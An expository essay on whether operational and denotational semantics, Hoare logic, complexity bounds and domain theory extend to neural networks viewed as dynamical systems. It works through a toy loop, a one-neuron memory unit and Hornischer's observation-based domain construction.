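# Whether program semantics, logic, complexity bounds and verification have counterparts for neural networks viewed as dynamical systems

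## What do semantics, logic, complexity theory and verification establish about an ordinary program?

Program semantics gives programs a mathematical meaning, and program logics use that meaning to prove statements about what a program does. Complexity theory bounds the time and memory that a computation needs, and verification checks whether a program meets a requirement. An engineer can use these tools to establish a fact about a program for infinitely many inputs without running it on each one.

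The tools grew up around symbolic computation, which means computation specified by a program or machine table that manipulates discrete symbols. An artificial neural network works by sub-symbolic computation: it updates real-valued states by arithmetic, and nobody writes down the steps by which it tells a wasp from a fly. Hornischer, in *Semantics for Non-symbolic Computation*, proposes to give networks a semantics all the same, by treating them as dynamical systems, that is, as sets of states with a rule for the next state. Whether the classical theory survives that move depends on what the theory consists of, and one small program is enough to show most of it. For natural numbers n, starting from 0, it reads:

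*while n is greater than 1, replace n by n − 2*

Call this program P.

### Steps and their number

Operational semantics identifies the meaning of a program with the steps a machine takes when running it. A state of P is the current value of n. From 5, the machine goes to 3 and then to 1, where it stops because 1 fails the test. From 6, it goes to 4, then 2, then 0. Such a sequence of states is called an orbit. We can choose how finely to divide the steps. Hornischer (2021), in *Dynamical Systems via Domains*, describes a sorting procedure with three states and notes that they could be split further, down to the processor's memory entries.

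Each pass through P's loop subtracts 2 from n, so P makes n/2 passes, rounded down, which is two passes when n is 5 and three when n is 6. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the written input, and by that measure P is slow. Each further binary digit roughly doubles the number of passes, and the largest number with thirty binary digits, 1,073,741,823, takes 536,870,911 passes. The problem itself is easy, because a different program could read the last binary digit of n and return the same answer at once. Complexity theory therefore distinguishes the running time of one program from the difficulty of the problem it solves. Counting steps gives an upper bound on one program's running time, but a lower bound for every program that solves the problem is usually much harder to get.

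### The loop as a function

Denotational semantics treats the meaning of a program as a mathematical object, usually the function it computes. P returns 0 for even n and 1 for odd n, so its denotation is the function that maps n to its remainder on division by 2. This function is easy to see for P, but it is hard to find a method that derives it from the program text for every loop.

Markakis (2025), in *Denotational Semantics*, a Cambridge lecture course, starts from an equation. Running a loop amounts to making the test once and, if it succeeds, doing the body and then running the whole loop again. The function w that P computes must therefore satisfy

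w(n) = n if n ≤ 1, and w(n) = w(n − 2) if n > 1.

Here w appears on both sides of the equation. If F is the operation that takes any candidate w and returns the function on the right, then the meaning of P is a fixed point of F, a function w such that w = F(w).

Equations of this kind can have no solution or too many. Markakis gives f(x) = f(x) + 1, which no function on the integers satisfies, and f(x) = f(x), which every function satisfies. The remedy is to allow partial functions, which may have no value at some inputs, and to pick the solution that has values at the fewest inputs. A missing value represents a run that never ends.

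For P, we can build this solution from below, starting with w₀, the partial function with no values. Applying F gives w₁, which has values only at 0 and 1. Applying F again gives w₂, which has values only at 0, 1, 2 and 3. In general, wₖ has a value at n exactly when n is below 2k, and that value is the correct remainder. We can read wₖ as the results of all runs that finish in fewer than k passes. Any two of these functions agree wherever both have values, and their limit as k grows is the full remainder function.

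The construction takes the least solution because the equation can have others. Suppose the body is mistakenly written as "replace n by n". At 5, the equation then requires only that w(5) = w(5), so a solution can have w(5) = 17. The least solution, which is built from below, leaves w(5) undefined. This is correct because the machine stays at 5 forever.

### Domains

The partial functions in this argument are ordered by information, so w lies below w′ when w′ has every value that w has, and possibly more. A domain is a partial order of pieces of information in which consistent, growing approximations have a limit. The domains here also have a least element, ⊥, which carries no information; among partial functions it is w₀. Dana Scott introduced domains in 1969 as a general model of computation, according to the tutorial *Some topics in domain theory* (2021).

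An element of a domain is finite if, whenever a growing sequence has a limit at or above it, some member of the sequence is already at or above it. The partial function w₃ is finite because it has only six values, and a growing sequence whose limit includes all six must include them all by some stage. The full remainder function is not finite, because the wₖ grow towards it and none of them equals it. Every partial function on the natural numbers is still the limit of finite ones. The textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* uses the more common word "compact" for finite elements, and "algebraic" for domains with enough of them to approximate every element.

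A function between domains is Scott-continuous if it preserves order and limits of approximations. The operation F is Scott-continuous because computing F(w) at 5 requires only the value of w at 3, and if w is a limit, some finite stage already has that value. An operation that returns "yes" if a partial function has a value everywhere, and otherwise returns nothing, is not Scott-continuous. It preserves order but not limits, since it returns nothing on every wₖ and "yes" on their limit. No machine could compute it, because the machine would have to inspect infinitely many values before returning "yes".

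The construction of the loop's meaning required only continuity. The least fixed point theorem applies to any domain with a least element ⊥ and any Scott-continuous F from the domain to itself. The sequence ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), … increases, and its limit is the least fixed point of F. Because F is continuous, applying F to the limit gives the limit of the same sequence without its first member. Dropping the first member doesn't change the limit, so the limit is a fixed point. If e is any other fixed point, then ⊥ lies below e. Applying F to both sides shows that F(⊥) lies below F(e), which is e. Repeating this step shows that every member of the sequence lies below e, so the limit does too.

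The theorem also applies to domains that hold information about real numbers. The elements of the interval domain are the closed intervals [a, b], together with the whole real line as ⊥. An interval lies above any other interval that contains it, because a smaller interval gives more information about the number. The intervals [1, 2], [1.4, 1.5], [1.41, 1.42] and so on have as their limit the interval that contains only the square root of 2.

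The whole line is the only finite element here. The interval [1, 2], for example, is the limit of [0.9, 2.1], [0.99, 2.01] and so on, none of which lies inside it. But an interval [a, b] can still approximate [c, d] in a weaker sense. If [a, b] contains [c, d] with room to spare at both ends, then any sequence that shrinks to [c, d] enters [a, b] at a finite stage. Domains in which every element is the limit of such approximations are called continuous domains, and *Domain Theory* (Abramsky and Jung, 1994) covers them alongside the algebraic ones.

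The loop's test, whether a number is greater than 1, always has an answer for natural numbers, but not for real numbers known only through shrinking intervals. The interval [0.99, 1.01] does not settle whether the number is greater than 1, and if the number is exactly 1, later intervals that extend to both sides of 1 do not settle it either. A Scott-continuous test on the reals therefore has no answer at 1.

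### Proofs about programs

A denotation covers everything P computes, but often we want to know only one fact, such as that P turns every odd number into 1. A Hoare triple {φ}P{ψ} means that if φ holds before P runs and P ends, ψ holds afterwards. Hoare (1969) introduced these triples in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, writing the braces around the program instead, and gave proof rules for a small language.

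Proving the triple {n odd} P {n = 1} takes two of those rules. By the axiom for assignments, for "n is odd" to hold after the machine replaces n by n − 2, "n − 2 is odd" must hold before, and it does whenever n is odd and greater than 1. So "n is odd" is an invariant, which describes a set of states that the loop never leaves. By Hoare's rule for iteration, when the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the test fails. At that point n is an odd natural number not greater than 1, so n = 1.

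Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, adding 1 to a counter at each pass. P is this program with y = 2 and the counter left out. The counter ends as the quotient, which for y = 2 is the number of passes P makes. Hoare proves in twelve lines, with no precondition, that x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient. This includes the case y = 0, where the program subtracts 0 forever. The triple is still true because it applies only to runs that end. Hoare acknowledged that the rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates.

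A triple expresses partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program terminate. *How can we reason about software* (Leroy, 2021) traces the method for proving termination to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1949, before Hoare's paper, on how to check a routine that computes factorials by addition. Turing asked the programmer to supply a quantity that decreases continually and reaches zero when the machine stops, and added that a suitable choice also bounds the running time. For P, n/2 rounded down is such a quantity. It drops by exactly 1 at each pass and is 0 at the end, so P always stops, and the starting value is the exact number of passes.

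In practice, someone has to find the invariant. Leroy describes how Robert Floyd, in 1967, turned a program annotated with assertions into a list of logical implications that, if true, guarantee that the assertions fit together. Floyd hoped that the programmer would need to annotate only the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and that a mechanical theorem prover would do the rest. Hoare's guarantee also depends on the machine, since it holds provided that the implementation obeys the axioms used in the proof. Those axioms concern whole numbers. Hoare lists real arithmetic, which neural networks use, among the things his paper does not cover, though he expected no great difficulty there.

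### Agreement between the kinds of meaning

A program can be described by the steps it executes, the function it computes, and the statements one can prove about it. These descriptions are useful together only if they agree. Hornischer names the forms this agreement should take.

The logic should be sound with respect to the steps, meaning that every provable triple is true of the runs a machine makes. Leroy notes that soundness is easy to prove for Floyd's rules.

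Between the function and the steps, the least one expects is that the denotation has a value at n exactly when the run from n ends, and that it is the value the machine returns. Full abstraction asks for more, namely that two programs have the same denotation exactly when no surrounding program can tell them apart. P and the program that reads the last binary digit pass this test, provided that the surrounding program sees results and has no stopwatch. (The denotation drops all information about cost.)

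For richer languages full abstraction can fail. The standard example is PCF, a small functional language in which programs can take other functions as inputs. Its usual domain contains a function called parallel-or, which returns "true" as soon as either of its two arguments is true, even if the computation of the other never ends. PCF cannot express this function, because it evaluates one thing at a time and may get stuck on the argument that never finishes. Some pairs of PCF programs differ only when given parallel-or as input. No surrounding PCF program can supply it, so the two programs behave alike everywhere in PCF but have different denotations. Adding parallel-or to the language makes the same domain semantics fully abstract. Full abstraction therefore depends on both the domain and the language, because the language determines which surrounding programs are available to distinguish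 two programs.

The agreement between function and logic comes from Marshall Stone's 1936 theorem that every Boolean algebra (an abstract system of propositions with "and", "or" and "not") is the algebra of clopen sets of some space. A clopen set is both open and closed, so both membership and non-membership can be observed. The points of Stone's space are the consistent ways of answering yes or no to every proposition. Each proposition corresponds to the set of points where its answer is yes, so the algebra and the space determine each other.

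*Domain Theory and the Logic of Observable Properties* (Abramsky, 1987) extends this duality to programs, with denotations as the points. The properties are the observable ones, which finite information about a run can establish. "Input 5 gives output 1" is observable for P, and w₃ is the first approximation to have it. "P ends on every input" is true but not observable, since no wₖ has it. P's function and the full list of its observable properties (0 gives 0, 1 gives 1, 2 gives 0, and so on) each determine the other.

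For P that is obvious. Abramsky proved for a whole language of data types and programs that the domain semantics and the logic each determine the other up to isomorphism, and published the idea separately as *Domain Theory in Logical Form* (1987). This is useful because a logic for a new kind of computation can be derived routinely from its denotational description, whereas earlier researchers had to invent one. But the original work covers algebraic domains, and the interval domain is continuous but not algebraic. Jung reports in *Continuous domain theory in logical form* (2013) that adapting the work to continuous domains "proved much more difficult" and took up a good part of the following years.

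Duality also suggests a second way to read a Hoare triple. If a program P always ends, {φ}P{ψ} means that every state satisfying φ lies in P⁻¹(ψ), the set of inputs that P takes to a result with property ψ. For the loop, P⁻¹(n = 1) is the set of odd numbers. This reading refers to a function and two sets, but not to the program text.

### What nobody can decide about programs

Programs, like networks, are not transparent in general. The halting problem is an example: no program H can take the text of any program and an input and always determine correctly whether the run ends. If H existed, one could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program ends when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. D would loop for ever if H output "ends" and stop if H output "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore ends if H outputs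 "runs for ever" and runs for ever if H outputs "ends", so H is wrong either way.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's denotation that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns the remainder on division by 2". No program can decide from the text alone which programs have such a property. The proof assumes that the function that is undefined on every input lacks the property (otherwise the same argument applies to the property's negation) and uses a program A that has it. Given any program Q and input m, one can write a new program that first runs Q on m, discards the result, and then behaves like A. The new program has the property exactly when Q halts on m, so a procedure that decided the property would also decide halting.

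A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it can certify every true claim of its kind. Because halting is undecidable, no proof system for triples can be both. The triple {n = m} Q {false} is true exactly when Q never halts on m. If a sound system could prove every true triple, we could decide whether Q halts on m by running Q on m while searching through all proofs for one of this triple. Eventually either the run would halt or the search would find a proof.

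We can still prove that P halts, because the theorems rule out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Some weaker questions are also decidable. For example, we can find out whether Q halts on m within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. A computer with finite memory has finitely many states, so in principle a checker could follow a run until it stops or a state repeats, although the number of states doubles with every bit of memory. Verification of real software works within these limits by using sound methods that sometimes give no answer, bounds on the length of a run, and invariants that people supply, and a theory of neural networks should not be held to a higher standard.

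The results also differ in whether they need written code or only states and a rule for moving between them. The orbit 5 → 3 → 1, the invariant "n is odd" and the reading of a triple through P⁻¹ need only states and a rule. Hornischer (2021) describes any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of symbolic computation, in these terms, with a state consisting of the tape's contents, the position on the tape and the machine's internal state. But the method that derived P's denotation from its loop test and loop body needs a text with parts. Full abstraction needs surrounding programs, and the halting argument needs a program that accepts program texts, including its own, as input. A trained network has states and an update rule, but it is much less clear what would count as its text.

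## In what sense is a neural network a dynamical system?

A dynamical system consists of a state space X, the set of states the system can be in, and a transition rule T, which gives the next state or the set of possible next states. The orbit of a state x is the sequence x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on. If every state has exactly one next state, the system is deterministic.

The program P from the previous section is a dynamical system whose states are the natural numbers. Its rule T takes n to n − 2 if n is greater than 1. At 0 and 1, where P stops, we can either give no next state, so that the orbit ends, or set T(n) = n. A state with T(x) = x is called a fixed point, though the fixed point in the semantics of P was a function rather than a single state. Setting T(n) = n is convenient, but it makes a finished program look like one that never terminates, such as the mistaken loop with the body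 "replace n by n", which also stays at 5 forever. To tell the two cases apart, we have to mark the states where the program has stopped or leave them without a next state.

Hornischer's 2021 thesis treats both programs and neural networks as dynamical systems. A program has discrete states that can be listed one after another, and each may have several possible next states, while a network has real-valued states, each with a single next state. Both change in steps. Other systems change continuously, such as a thermostat, whose state consists of the room temperature and the flow of hot water into the radiator. We can also describe a thermostat in steps by choosing a time interval, say one second, and treating the state one second later as the next state.

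### A neuron that stores one bit

The running example, called the memory unit, is a single neuron that feeds its output back into itself. Its state x lies between 0 and 1. At each step the neuron multiplies x by a weight of 2 and subtracts 0.5, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

Where the cut-off has no effect, a fixed point must satisfy x = 2x − 0.5, so x = 0.5. The other two fixed points are 0 and 1. At 0 the formula gives −0.5, which the cut-off raises to 0, and at 1 it gives 1.5, which the cut-off lowers to 1.

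The orbit from 0.4 is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, … and the orbit from 0.6 is 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1, … Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the rule shows that the new distance from 0.5 is 2(x − 0.5), so each step doubles the distance until the cut-off stops it. Every state below 0.5 therefore ends at 0 and every state above it ends at 1. States close to 0.5 take longer, and from 0.501 the unit needs nine steps to reach 1.

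An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system approaches from every sufficiently close starting state. The fixed points 0 and 1 are attractors, but the fixed point 0.5 is not, because any deviation from it grows. The two attractors let the unit store a bit despite small amounts of noise. If noise pushes the state from 0 to 0.2, the next step returns it to 0.

### Layers, runs and training

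People use "the network" for at least three dynamical systems, and a guarantee about one of them may tell us little about the others.

In a feed-forward network, each layer's activations determine the next layer's, with no feedback. A state can consist of the current layer's index and activations. A network with fifty layers takes fifty steps on every input, so it always terminates. The useful guarantees are about which outputs a set of inputs can produce, for example that every image within a certain distance of a given picture of a stop sign receives the same label as that picture. Such a guarantee has the form of a Hoare triple, whose precondition specifies the set of images and whose postcondition specifies the label.

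If a network's outputs have the same form as its inputs, we can feed them back in, and the whole network becomes the rule for one step of a longer run. The memory unit is a recurrent system of this kind. So is a language model that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its state is the text so far, and each step passes through all the layers once and appends a token. The rule is deterministic if the model always takes the most probable token, and it gives a set of possible next states if the model draws tokens at random. The model computes each step with real-valued activations, but these states are strings of symbols, so the model is a continuous system within a step and a discrete one from step to step.

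The useful guarantees about a run are those that hold at every step, such as invariants. The states from 0 to 0.4 form an invariant of the memory unit, because the rule takes all of them to states between 0 and 0.3. A bound on a single step is much weaker. One step of the memory unit at most doubles the difference between two states, but repeated steps take 0.499 and 0.501 to opposite extremes.

Training changes the weights. If it changed the memory unit's rule from 2x − 0.5 to 0.5x + 0.25, the state 0.5 would still be fixed, but each step would halve the distance from it. Every orbit would then approach 0.5, and the unit would lose its stored bit. Each point in the space of weights is thus a complete rule for running a network, and training moves from one rule to another.

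The next weights depend on the current weights and on the batch of data that the learning algorithm receives. The weights alone therefore don't determine what comes next. Hornischer puts the data into the state to solve this. If w stands for the weights, d = d₀d₁d₂… for an infinite sequence of batches, and L for the learning rule, then

T(w, d) = (L(w, d₀), d₁d₂…).

Each step uses up the first batch and moves the remaining ones forward. The rule is now deterministic, and the only randomness is in the choice of starting weights and data.

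A toy model has one weight w, which is also its prediction, and a learning rule that moves w halfway towards the number in the batch. Starting from w = 0 with the data 1, 1, 1, …, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. With the data 1, 0, 1, 0, …, it goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.3125, and eventually alternates between values near 2/3 and 1/3 without converging. *Universal Analog Computation* (Hornischer, 2025) describes training differently. The state consists only of the weights, and each state has a set of possible next states that depend on the batch. If each batch contains either 0 or 1, the possible next states from w = 0 are 0 and 0.5. This description is simpler, but it omits how probable each batch is.

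The probabilities are needed to answer long-run questions about training. Hornischer asks whether the weights converge, get stuck in a poor region or wander all over the space, and when the starting weights and data are random, the answer can only be a probability. Ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run statistical behaviour, usually assumes that an update doesn't change the probability of finding the system in a given set of states. Hornischer's definition of a dynamical system drops this assumption because there is no reason to expect it to hold for training. In the toy model, for example, if the starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single batch containing 1 moves all of them to 0.5 or above.

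A theorem that training probably converges does not establish what the finished network does with a particular image. A proof about the finished network holds for one setting of the weights, so any further update requires checking the proof again.

### If the network is already a program

Nearly every artificial neural network runs on a digital computer, as a program that multiplies and adds finite-precision numbers. Like any other program, it already has an operational and a denotational semantics, which raises the question of why anyone should look for another semantics.

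Part of the answer is that the program text contains little of what we want to know. Two networks, one that recognises insects and one that recognises road signs, can run exactly the same code and differ only in their weights, which the code reads in as data. The method that derived P's meaning from its loop test and loop body would describe the arithmetic correctly but give almost no insight into either network.

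Hornischer also distinguishes understanding a specific network from understanding a whole class of networks. Questions about a class include when two networks count as equivalent, which of several equivalent networks is the simplest, and how to combine networks without retraining. Programs are equivalent when they have the same denotation, but this test is too strict for the code of a network, because the same network computes slightly different functions on two chips that round differently. A semantics with real-valued states can treat both functions as approximations of one system.

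But the objection still partly holds, because people use the program. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent the number 0.5 + 2⁻⁶⁰ and rounds it to 0.5. From that starting state, the real-valued memory unit reaches 1 after 59 steps, while the program stays at 0.5 forever. The program does at least follow the true orbit of a nearby state, 0.5. In some systems, an orbit computed with small rounding errors at each step stays close to some true orbit, a general property that Hornischer describes as shadowing. Even then, the true orbit may start on the other side of an important boundary from the original state.

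*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Relationship between Symbolic and Non-symbolic Computation* (Tabor, 2009) recounts a dispute about how neural networks relate to symbolic thought. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn held that networks could at most implement symbolic thought, as assembly language implements a BASIC program, so a theory of thought could ignore them. Paul Smolensky argued that networks refine the symbolic description by adding information about the algorithm. In our case the levels are reversed, with the digital program below the real-valued network. The program merely implements the network where rounding makes no difference, but refines it near 0.5, where rounding decides the outcome. A guarantee proved for the real-valued network therefore needs a margin for rounding errors before anyone can rely on it for the program.

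### Does every dynamical system compute?

A swinging pendulum is a dynamical system too, and few people would say it computes anything. If many dynamical systems don't compute, it is unclear why a semantics for all of them should count as a semantics of computation.

Hornischer claims only that every computation can be described as a dynamical system. He sets aside the question of whether every dynamical system is a computation as a deep philosophical issue, but the 2021 thesis sketches an argument that the two classes differ little. The argument is that neural networks compute if any sub-symbolic system does, that they can approximate any dynamical system under mild conditions, and that whatever such computations can effectively approximate is plausibly a computation. The last step looks weak, because the fact that a network can compute a pendulum's motion to six decimal places does not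 show that the pendulum itself computes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that the mathematical theory of computation deals with computation in the abstract, and that its relation to physical systems requires separate investigation. On the simplest account, a physical system computes if we can map its states to the states of an abstract computation so that the physical transitions match the computational ones. *Dynamical Systems Theory for Transparent Symbolic Computation in Neuronal Networks* (Carmantini, 2017) uses a definition of this kind, which requires a correspondence between the dynamics of a network and those of a formal system.

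Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such mappings are too easy to find. If a rock passes through three different temperatures during an afternoon, and we map these to 5, 3 and 1, then by this standard the rock has run P. A stricter test could require the mapping to cover what the rock would have done from 6 as well, which would rule this example out. The rule of a dynamical system determines what follows from every state, so it provides more information than the history of one afternoon. But a great many natural systems would pass even the stricter test.

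Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account adds the requirement that a computing system have a particular function. According to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science review *Physical Computation*, the account defines a computing system as a physical mechanism whose function is to process "vehicles", the things it operates on, according to rules. A network trained to label photographs has such a function, unlike a pendulum hanging from a branch. Piccinini also distinguishes digital from analogue computation. A digital mechanism can normally distinguish its digits unambiguously, whereas continuous variables can be measured only within a margin of error. The memory unit is analogue while its state is changing and behaves much like a digital device once it has settled at 0 or 1.

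A theorem about states and rules is true of pendulums whether or not pendulums compute, so the theorems don't depend on this debate. Hornischer allows readers to drop the word "computation" altogether. However, the theorems don't determine what the states represent. For example, whoever uses the unit with the rule 2x − 0.5 has to decide to read 0 and 1 as the two values of a bit, because the rule doesn't include that interpretation.

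Cognitive scientists have argued over the same boundary. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, as an alternative to the view that they are digital computers. Every digital computer is a dynamical system under Hornischer's definition, so van Gelder needed a narrower one for his proposal to be an alternative. For him, a system is dynamical if distances between its states, or amounts of time, matter to its behaviour. The memory unit qualifies because its distance from 0.5 determines how many steps it takes. P arguably qualifies too, because its starting number determines how many passes it makes. Critics objected that van Gelder's criteria also fit Turing machines.

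Marco Giunti's book *Computation, Dynamics and Cognition* holds that all computational systems are dynamical systems. The annotated reading list *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* accepts that claim but objects that Giunti defines computation so narrowly that even the sine function counts as uncomputable. Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, argues that an account of cognition needs both computational and dynamical notions, and that the real task is to understand how structures that process information emerge in complex dynamical systems. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, also sees no need to choose between the two, and suggests comparing cognition with analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which works with flowing water.

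Tabor goes further and argues that some dynamical systems do things that no symbolic computation can do. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the system either doubles or halves it at each step, provided that the result doesn't exceed 1. Recording the operation used at each step gives a string of symbols. From 3/4, the system has to halve before it can double, and the doublings never outnumber the halvings, just as closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when we read a formula from left to right. A Turing machine can generate these strings. Now suppose the system divides by 3 instead of 2. A theorem of Tabor's implies that for some starting states, no Turing machine generates the resulting set of strings. This is because different starting states allow different sets of strings, and there are uncountably many starting states but only countably many Turing machines.

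An obvious objection is that the real world is noisy and infinite precision is unrealistic. Tabor answers that linguists learn much from machines with infinitely many states, although they observe only finite sentences, and that calculus is simpler on the full continuum of real numbers. Tabor also grants that, in these examples, systems that a Turing machine can simulate can approximate the others well. These are good reasons to keep real-valued states in the theory, but they are not evidence that a physical network can outdo a Turing machine, because the extra behaviour comes from the infinitely many digits of the starting state, and a measurement reveals only finitely many of them.

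## How can domain theory describe a system whose states are real numbers?

We may know from a measurement only that the memory unit's state lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The interval domain has an element for this information. To describe a system, we also need a map that takes partial information about the present state to partial information about the next one. Edalat (1995) supplied such a map in *Dynamical Systems, Measures, and Fractals via Domain Theory*. In *Continuous Domains for Function Spaces Using Spectral Compactification*, Farjudian and Jung (2024) credit Edalat's work on dynamical systems with starting the use of domains as a computational framework for mathematical analysis.

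### Sets of states as partial information

Edalat works with sets of states instead of single states. The upper space of a state space X consists of all nonempty compact subsets of X. (In the real numbers, the compact sets are those that are closed and bounded.) These subsets are ordered by reverse inclusion, so smaller sets lie higher, as in the interval domain. The maximal elements are the single-member sets {x}. Unlike the interval domain, the upper space also contains sets with gaps, such as {0, 1}, which represents the information that the memory unit has settled at one of its two extremes.

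If f is the system's rule, the map on the upper space takes a set A to f(A), the set of all f(x) with x in A. For the memory unit, [0.6, 0.7] goes to [0.7, 0.9], then to [0.9, 1] and then to {1}, so a rough measurement gives an exact prediction after three steps. The interval [0.4, 0.6] instead widens to [0.3, 0.7], then to [0.1, 0.9] and then to [0, 1], where the measurement no longer rules out any state.

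This map is Scott-continuous if f is continuous, because the sets are compact. The limit of a shrinking sequence of nonempty compact sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … is their intersection, which is never empty. Suppose y lies in every f(Aₙ). Then every Aₙ contains a state xₙ with f(xₙ) = y, and by compactness the xₙ accumulate at some state x that lies in all the Aₙ. Since f is continuous, f(x) = y. So applying f to the intersection of the Aₙ gives the same set as intersecting the f(Aₙ), which is what Scott-continuity requires. This can fail for sets that are not compact. For example, the intervals (0, 1/n] have an empty intersection, but a constant function maps each of them to the same single point.

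The least fixed point theorem, which gave the loop P its meaning, also applies to dynamical systems. A fixed point of the new map is a set A with f(A) = A, and Hornischer notes that attractors are, in the interesting cases, such fixed points. For the memory unit, the least element is [0, 1], which the rule maps onto itself, so the theorem gives only the whole state space. But the rule also maps [0.6, 1] into itself, so we can apply the theorem to the compact subsets of [0.6, 1]. The sequence is then [0.6, 1], [0.7, 1], [0.9, 1], {1}, and the least fixed point is the attractor {1}. If training has changed the rule to 0.5x + 0.25, we can start from the whole space and get the sequence [0, 1], [0.25, 0.75], [0.375, 0.625], ..., which converges to {0.5}. Some fixed points are not attractors, such as {0.5} for the original unit.

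The upper space works best when X is locally compact, meaning that every state has a compact neighbourhood. Edalat and Heckmann's *A Computational Model for Metric Spaces* gives a model for every space in which distances are defined. The model's elements are balls, each given by a centre x and a radius r, and the ball (y, s) lies above (x, r) if the distance between x and y is at most r − s. The paper uses this model to prove Banach's fixed point theorem, which states that a rule that shrinks all distances by at least some fixed factor has exactly one fixed point if the space is complete.

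The rule 0.5x + 0.25 illustrates the proof. It halves all distances, so we let it take the ball (x, r) to (0.5x + 0.25, 0.5r). Starting from (0, 0.5), we get (0.25, 0.25), (0.375, 0.125) and so on. Each ball lies above the one before, and the radii shrink to 0, so the limit is a single state, the fixed point 0.5. Edalat and Heckmann also derive the classical result that a finite collection of such shrinking rules, applied together, has exactly one nonempty compact attractor. Many fractals are attractors of this kind. For example, the rules x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 together take [0, 1] to its outer thirds, and applying them repeatedly gives the Cantor set in the limit.

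A set of states doesn't include probabilities, which we need to answer questions about training. Edalat's *Domain theory and integration* assigns weights to finitely many elements of the upper space and shows that any bounded measure on a compact metric space is the limit of an increasing sequence of these weightings. To approximate the uniform distribution on [0, 1], we can put all the weight on [0, 1], then half on each half of the interval, then a quarter on each quarter. Each stage gives bounds on averages. For the average state, the bounds are 0 and 1, then 0.25 and 0.75, then 0.375 and 0.625.

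For systems that change continuously, the unknown is a function of time, which makes the domain harder to choose. Farjudian and Jung recall that the continuous functions from a space X to a bounded-complete domain with more than one element form a domain of the same kind exactly when X is core-compact, a condition close to local compactness. Some methods for solving differential equations advance in time steps and produce bounds that jump at every step. Treating these bounds as continuous functions requires an unusual topology on the time axis, built from half-open intervals, and the axis is then no longer core-compact. Farjudian and Jung therefore embed X in a larger core-compact space. They run the algorithms on X and use the larger space to analyse what is computable.

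### A domain built from observations

Hornischer's construction also enlarges the state space, but it starts from measurements. An observation is a set of states, and a measurement can determine that the system is in one of them. *Toward a Logic for Neural Networks* (2019) contains an early version of the idea. It orders the possible behaviours of a system and gives conditions under which the order is an algebraic domain. The 2021 thesis builds a domain in finite stages for a far wider class of systems.

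To build one stage, we cover the state space with finitely many observations. For the memory unit we can use four cells:

A = [0, 0.25), B = [0.25, 0.5), C = [0.5, 0.75), D = [0.75, 1].

A round bracket means the cell excludes that endpoint. The rule takes every state in A to 0, which is in A, and every state in D to 1, which is in D. It maps B onto [0, 0.5), so a state in B moves to A or B, and it maps C onto [0.5, 1), so a state in C moves to C or D. The result is a finite system with four states and six transitions. The memory unit is deterministic, but the finite system is nondeterministic because B contains both 0.3, which moves to 0.1 in A, and 0.4, which moves to 0.3 in B.

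Next we observe the unit a fixed number of times and record the cell each time. Four observations starting from 0.4 give the history BBAA. Two observations can give six different histories. The probabilities below assume that all starting states between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

| History | Starting states | Probability | Possible next histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 ≤ x < 0.25 | 1/4 | AA |
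| BA | 0.25 ≤ x < 0.375 | 1/8 | AA |
| BB | 0.375 ≤ x < 0.5 | 1/8 | BA or BB |
| CC | 0.5 ≤ x < 0.625 | 1/8 | CC or CD |
| CD | 0.625 ≤ x < 0.75 | 1/8 | DD |
| DD | 0.75 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1/4 | DD |

The elements of the finite domain are the nonempty sets of histories, again ordered by reverse inclusion. Six histories give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 elements. The least element is the set of all six, and each maximal element contains a single history. The map on this domain takes a set of histories to the set of all histories that can follow at least one of them, so {BA, BB} goes to {AA, BA, BB}. Hornischer takes this step from the Smyth powerdomain, a standard construction in domain theory that turns a nondeterministic rule into an ordinary function on sets.

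We can refine the stage by observing for longer or by using smaller cells. Longer observation removes some of the nondeterminism. After BB the next two observations may be BA or BB, but a third observation determines which, since BBA is followed by BA and BBB by BB. Longer observation alone never separates 0 from 0.1, because both have the history AAA…, so separating them requires smaller cells. Every finer domain has a map to the coarser one that drops the additional detail, for instance by shortening BBA to BB.

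The dynamical domain is the limit of all these finite domains. Each of its elements consists of one element from each stage, chosen so that they agree when we forget detail. The map is the difficult part to construct. Applying the finite maps stage by stage is not enough, because at any stage a single history can have several successors, while a fully specified state of a deterministic system should have only one. Hornischer proves that there is a largest Scott-continuous map on the limit that takes maximal elements to maximal elements and gives at least as much information as the finite map at every stage. The maximal elements with this map form a dynamical system, which Hornischer calls the system modelled by the domain.

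If we keep halving the cells of the memory unit, the maximal elements are the numbers from 0 to 1, plus one extra state at each boundary between cells. The extra state at the boundary 0.5 lies immediately below it and has the history BBB…. The limit contains this history because B, BB, BBB and so on are all possible, but no real number has it, because every state below 0.5 eventually reaches 0. Together, the extra states have probability zero. For example, a run of n B's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which tends to zero as n grows, so BBB… has probability zero.

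The additional states can remove a jump from a system's rule. For example, a neuron with a hard threshold outputs 0 if x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. This rule jumps at 0.5, so the corresponding map on the upper space is not Scott-continuous. The modelled system separates 0.5, where the output is 1, from the state immediately below it, where the output is 0, so the rule no longer jumps anywhere.

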